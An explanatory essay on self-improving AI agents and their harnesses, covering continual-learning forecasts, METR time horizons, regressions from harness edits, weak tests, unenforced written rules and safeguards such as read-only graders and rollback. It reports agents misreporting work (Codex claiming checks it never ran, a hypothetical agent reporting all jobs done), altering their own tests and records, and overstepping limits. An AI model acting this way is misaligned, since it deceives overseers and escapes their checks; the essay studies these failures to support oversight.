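Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A student normally learns by playing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and the teacher then uses what went wrong to write instructions for the next student, who has never played. No student will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. An agent that relies on notes is in the same position, because it starts every task as a beginner with longer instructions.

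The analogy works better for some skills than for others. A harness can store programs as well as advice, and a program such as the payment check that Gan and colleagues tested works without practice. Judging which part of an interview will interest listeners is much harder to write down as a program or as advice. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, says that once a person works out how to get AI to do a particular task, the problem stays solved. That is true of a saved workflow, but the person has done the learning rather than the AI.

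In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that AI companies were spending heavily to train models on particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence was not imminent if they couldn't. He expected some company to release a product in 2026 that it called continual learning, but thought human-level ability might take another five to ten years.

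Patel's forecast changed sharply in November 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. The forecast changed mainly because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Patel argues that results in AI research are also easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. Patel also cites the evaluation organization METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

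Patel makes the new forecast without withdrawing the objection to notes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), posted eleven days later, Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, but "it can't be my video editor." Patel now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so produce systems as generally capable as people. This prediction is about future training methods, and it gives no reason to think that better harnesses would be enough.

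### What would settle the disagreement

On all these views, better models will need less help with any given task. The views differ on tasks that take many context windows or require an unfamiliar skill. If the absorption argument is right, a minimal harness will eventually do as well as the best one available, even on those tasks. Weng's view implies that learned habits will stop making a difference, while access to outside information and tools will still matter. If Patel's 2025 argument is right, some skills will stay out of reach until the model itself learns from practice, however good its notes are.

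Researchers could test the first prediction by running each new model on the same long tasks in both a minimal harness and the best harness found by search for that model, with equal computation. If the performance gap between the two harnesses shrank towards zero over successive generations, that would support the idea that models absorb the harness's work. The gap is still large in some cases, such as for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

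Testing Patel's argument requires comparing notes with training on the same experience. A model would first work through 200 tasks in an unfamiliar job. One copy of the model would then keep its weights and receive the notes and programs written during that work. The other would train on the same trajectories and start with an empty memory. Both would attempt new tasks in that job, and some unrelated ones to check whether training had damaged other abilities. If the trained copy clearly did better, even after accounting for the computation used in training, that would show that something in the experience could not be written down.

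The study by Ye and colleagues comes closest to this comparison, and the two approaches nearly tied on average. Training did better on procedures, and the harness did better on chemistry. This is the opposite of what the saxophone analogy might suggest, since procedures are easier to write down than expertise, but the chemistry harness included working tools for checking molecules, and the trained model had only 500 example runs to learn from. The model also learned from a stronger model's corrections rather than from its own practice, so Patel's question remains open.

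## Reliability when the agent runs unattended

Training a model and rewriting its harness can both raise an agent's average score, but a higher average doesn't make an agent safe to leave alone. An agent is reliable enough to run unattended if it meets four conditions:

- It succeeds at the same task nearly every time, not only on some runs.
- It can still do what it could do before its latest edit.
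- It stays within the limits that people have set.
- When it fails, a person or a program notices.

Suppose two versions of the web shop agent have the same average score because each completes 90 of 100 nightly jobs. Version A fails at the same ten jobs every night, so the developer gives those to a person. Version B fails at a different ten each night, sometimes edits the billing module, and reports all 100 jobs as done.

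### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

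*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. METR had earlier warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and the update added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

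Headline figures like these usually refer to 50% success, and the 80% horizon is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, though METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours using GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, and about three hours using Opus 4.6's.

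Many unattended jobs need a success rate far above 80%. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds if the curve through its two figures held at higher success rates. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimates. The curve is also a poor guide to short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI.

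The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is on each task, which an average success rate doesn't. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, a task chosen at random has about a 34% chance of succeeding six times in a row. The chance would be 1.6% if every task succeeded half the time. A developer can therefore find jobs that an agent does dependably by running each one several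 times, provided the agent doesn't change afterwards.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how many hours an agent can safely work alone. METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. The November update included some work that requires judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that an agent may do poorly if it has to write the tests for its own improvements.

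### Edits that pass their tests

A developer who tests an agent learns about one version of it. If the agent edits its harness every night, next week's version is a different program, and the old results may no longer apply.

Retesting after each edit helps, but small test sets miss rare cases. A random set of 50 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing a situation that arises in one task out of 500. Declines in common abilities are also hard to detect. A developer needs about 200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80%. Small risks also accumulate over many edits. If each edit has a 2% chance of breaking something the tests don't cover, the chance of at least one such fault after 20 edits is about a third.

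Human developers face the same problem. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, using the same model throughout. Each release ran twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The average solve rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend across releases. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23%. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

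Some of the variation in solve rates is noise. The two runs of a task had the same outcome in 87.7% of cases. At that level of agreement, chance alone would spread the solve rates of 35 equally good releases over about ten percentage points, and the observed spread was 16. The agent solved about 24% of tasks in both runs, so roughly one success in five didn't repeat.

Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4 and had the same solve rate of 26%, but it used 52% more tokens per task. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, as did every other change that the researchers linked to a decline. Those tests check whether the code runs correctly but don't measure how well a model works with it.

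Declines most often followed changes to context management or to the code that communicates with the model. An agent that edits its harness to work around the limits of its context window will mostly change these same parts. The study shows that conventional software tests are too weak a check on such an agent's edits. It covers one harness that people maintain and one mid-sized model, so it doesn't measure how often self-editing agents damage themselves.

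Many harnesses lack thorough conventional tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call or decides whether to allow it. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision).

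A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it, so the researchers also inserted small artificial faults. The tests caught 34% of them on average, with projects ranging from 4% to 71%. If an agent introduced similar faults while editing this code, the existing tests would miss about two in three.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which generates tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Its tests also caught 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, while the best general-purpose test generator caught two. Better tests clearly help, but HarnessTester still missed more than four-fifths of the past bugs.

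An unattended agent is most at risk from bugs that produce no error message. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes one in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. When the model returned an empty reply, often after loading many files, the harness dropped the user's latest message and continued running.

The same study describes a session in which Codex claimed to have run checks with a tool it couldn't access. The harness had no record of the call, so a program that compared the agent's reports with the log could have caught the false claim. Token use is another simple warning sign. In the Qwen Code study, failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, so a harness could flag runs that use unusually many tokens without knowing the right answer.

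### Written and enforced limits

Compaction can drop a user's constraint, but even a rule that stays in the instruction file depends on the model to follow it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, measured how often Claude Code has a built-in control, such as a permission setting, that could enforce a written security rule. A language model found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Claude Code had a control that covered the whole rule for only 4.4% of the rules, or 14% to 17% under looser standards.

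A permission setting can block a particular command, such as one that displays stored credentials. It can't enforce a rule against committing passwords, because it doesn't check what a commit contains. It also can't restrict publishing to official releases, because it can't detect whether a release is under way. The web shop's billing rule is one of the easier rules to enforce, since a setting can block edits to a folder.

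The other 95% of rules may still be enforceable. Yan excluded hooks because they require a developer to write or connect extra code, and the study didn't look at checks outside Claude Code. The search also missed about a third of the rules in a sample of complete files. The main problem is that developers can't tell from the file which of their rules are enforced.

Written rules can still have a strong effect. Yan cites a study in which removing one sentence about the task's scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. A self-editing agent could delete such a sentence when it shortens an instruction file that has grown too long. Enforced limits have weaknesses too, and Yan cites evidence that the lists of forbidden commands in existing products are often fragile.

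There is less evidence from direct comparisons. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same rules file and put an enforced gate in front of a simulated service. On tasks where two of the rules clashed, three agents followed the task instructions and one kept to the rule. But a scripting error left the gate on in runs meant to test the file alone, so Dhuri could not determine whether the file changed what the agents did in those runs.

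### Unsafe versions that stay in use

An edited program can also become unsafe without changing, because the rules around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that check permissions before acting. The original program asks for current permission before every action. Language models edited it to reduce the cost of these checks, and each accepted version had to pass a full set of tests. The problem arises as follows:

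1. An edited program saves the answer and asks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This is cheaper and, at first, correct.
2. The service introduces delegated permission, so one person's access can depend on a grant from someone else.
3. The other person withdraws the grant. The token's version number stays the same, so the edited program keeps acting on the saved answer. The original program asks again and stops.

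After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited took unauthorized actions, although all had passed the earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

The researchers then gave every system the new rules and new tests. Whether the unsafe programs stopped running depended on which versions had to pass those tests:

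| Versions that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe programs in use, of 72 | Fully correct programs in use | Unsafe on further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with old scores reused | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Only the version to edit next | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Only the version to run | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues found the same fault when they used search code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the system still selected an unsafe program after 100 rounds, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. The unsafe programs still ranked highest on their old scores. In a matched comparison with recalculated scores, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the original tests, but three failed on new combinations of events.

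Rejecting bad edits doesn't keep an agent safe if the current version is also bad. A common rule is to keep the current version when every candidate fails. In all 14 cases where the current program and both candidates failed, this rule left the unsafe program running, and reverting to the original program restored safety.

Recovery also depended on which version of the program the models edited. In one experiment, models tried to repair 42 failed programs over six rounds. Fourteen cases remained unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original.

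The experiments used small programs, precise permission rules and tests assumed to be correct. Real rules are vaguer, and a service may change them without telling the people who run the agent. But the selection code came from real self-improving systems, so any agent that relies on old scores could have the same fault.

### Safeguards and their costs

Agents have altered their own tests and records, and poisoned tasks can leave lasting bad rules in an agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes the same separation for self-improving robots, with safety requirements and scoring criteria that stay fixed even when the software that implements the safeguards changes.

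Several self-improving systems already keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach, and an outside evaluator exposed the false circle-packing scores in the study by Luo and colleagues. None of these studies measured how much tampering the separation prevents. The main drawback is that people have to write the evaluator and repair it when a test is wrong.

An agent should also be unable to grant itself permissions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a permission system in which prohibitions override permissions, and a project file can't widen access until a person has marked its folder as trusted. In tests of one harness, later checks could not overturn a refusal, and files in untrusted folders could not add permissions. The harness did not yet meet a stricter requirement that all prohibitions take effect before any other check. Requiring trust also means more approval requests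 for people who relied on a project's shared permissions. Trusting a folder activates the permissions in its files, so the agent must not be able to edit those files afterwards.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested a way to screen rule files for excessive permissions. Their program runs the same task with full and restricted permissions to see whether the extra access is necessary. It detected all 314 malicious rules in the test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. The method requires extra runs for each rule, and it isn't designed to catch a bad rule that needs no extra access, such as an instruction to skip a test. The verifier in Wang and Akella's ext is similarly limited because it checks only specified rules.

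Zhang and colleagues tested a system that rolls back to an earlier version only if that version passes the current tests, and pauses if none does. Some versions that had passed the old tests failed the new ones, so returning to the last approved version without rechecking it is unsafe. In the main 12-round study, both this rollback method and full testing of every candidate ended with entirely correct programs. These programs saved more than 43% of the original's service costs, not counting the cost of the tests. Pausing causes downtime, and rollback can't undo a payment or recall an email.

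The same experiments support retesting after a policy change. Someone has to notice the change and write tests for it, and running the tests costs money. If retesting costs $20 and the edited program saves two cents per request, the savings cover the retesting only after 1,000 requests. To limit the work, a system can record which rules applied when it tested each version, then retest only the versions it might run.

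Human approval for certain edits is still mainly a proposal. Chakrabarti recommends it for edits that delete instructions, but none of these studies measured how many harmful edits reviewers catch. The Qwen Code releases suggest that human-led development doesn't reliably prevent declines in performance. Approval probably works better when the danger is visible in the edit, for example when the edit adds network access, changes a test or deletes a safety rule. If an agent makes 20 edits a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing only the most sensitive tenth reduces the daily review time from 100 minutes to ten.

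Any test that occasionally accepts an unsafe edit will eventually do so if the agent keeps proposing unsafe edits. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a system can keep accepting useful changes indefinitely while its total risk stays bounded. Bounding the risk requires the error rate to fall quickly enough that its sum over all proposals is finite. But a stricter test may also reject more good changes, until improvement effectively stops. The paper proves that continued improvement and bounded risk conflict under some conditions and are compatible under others. Its theorems concern changes to a model's parameters, but edits to a harness involve a similar trade-off.

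### Which deployments the evidence supports

The evidence supports unattended work when an agent has repeatedly done similar tasks in tests, a program can check the results, and people can discard or undo them. Speeding up GPU programs and preparing bug fixes for a developer to review both meet these conditions. The harness should stay fixed while the agent works, and code should enforce the agent's limits. The web shop agent could work overnight on a copy of the site, with a permission setting that blocks the billing folder and a cap on tokens. A developer would then review the changes before they went live.

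Self-improvement is reasonable in the same setting if the agent can propose new versions of its harness but can't switch to them itself. A separate system should test each proposal on tasks that weren't used in the search, because a harness can overfit to its benchmark. It should compare token use as well as success rates. The agent can update its notes and skills more freely if no essential limit depends on them, though they still need pruning so they don't grow indefinitely.

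The evidence doesn't support letting an agent edit its live harness while it makes payments, deletes customer data or manages access rights. It also doesn't support unattended work that depends mainly on judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Agents that can also rewrite their own improvement procedure should stay in controlled experiments for now. *Hyperagents* showed that such changes can raise scores, but *Who Improves the Robot?* found only limited evidence on whether agents remain safe after successive revisions of the procedure.
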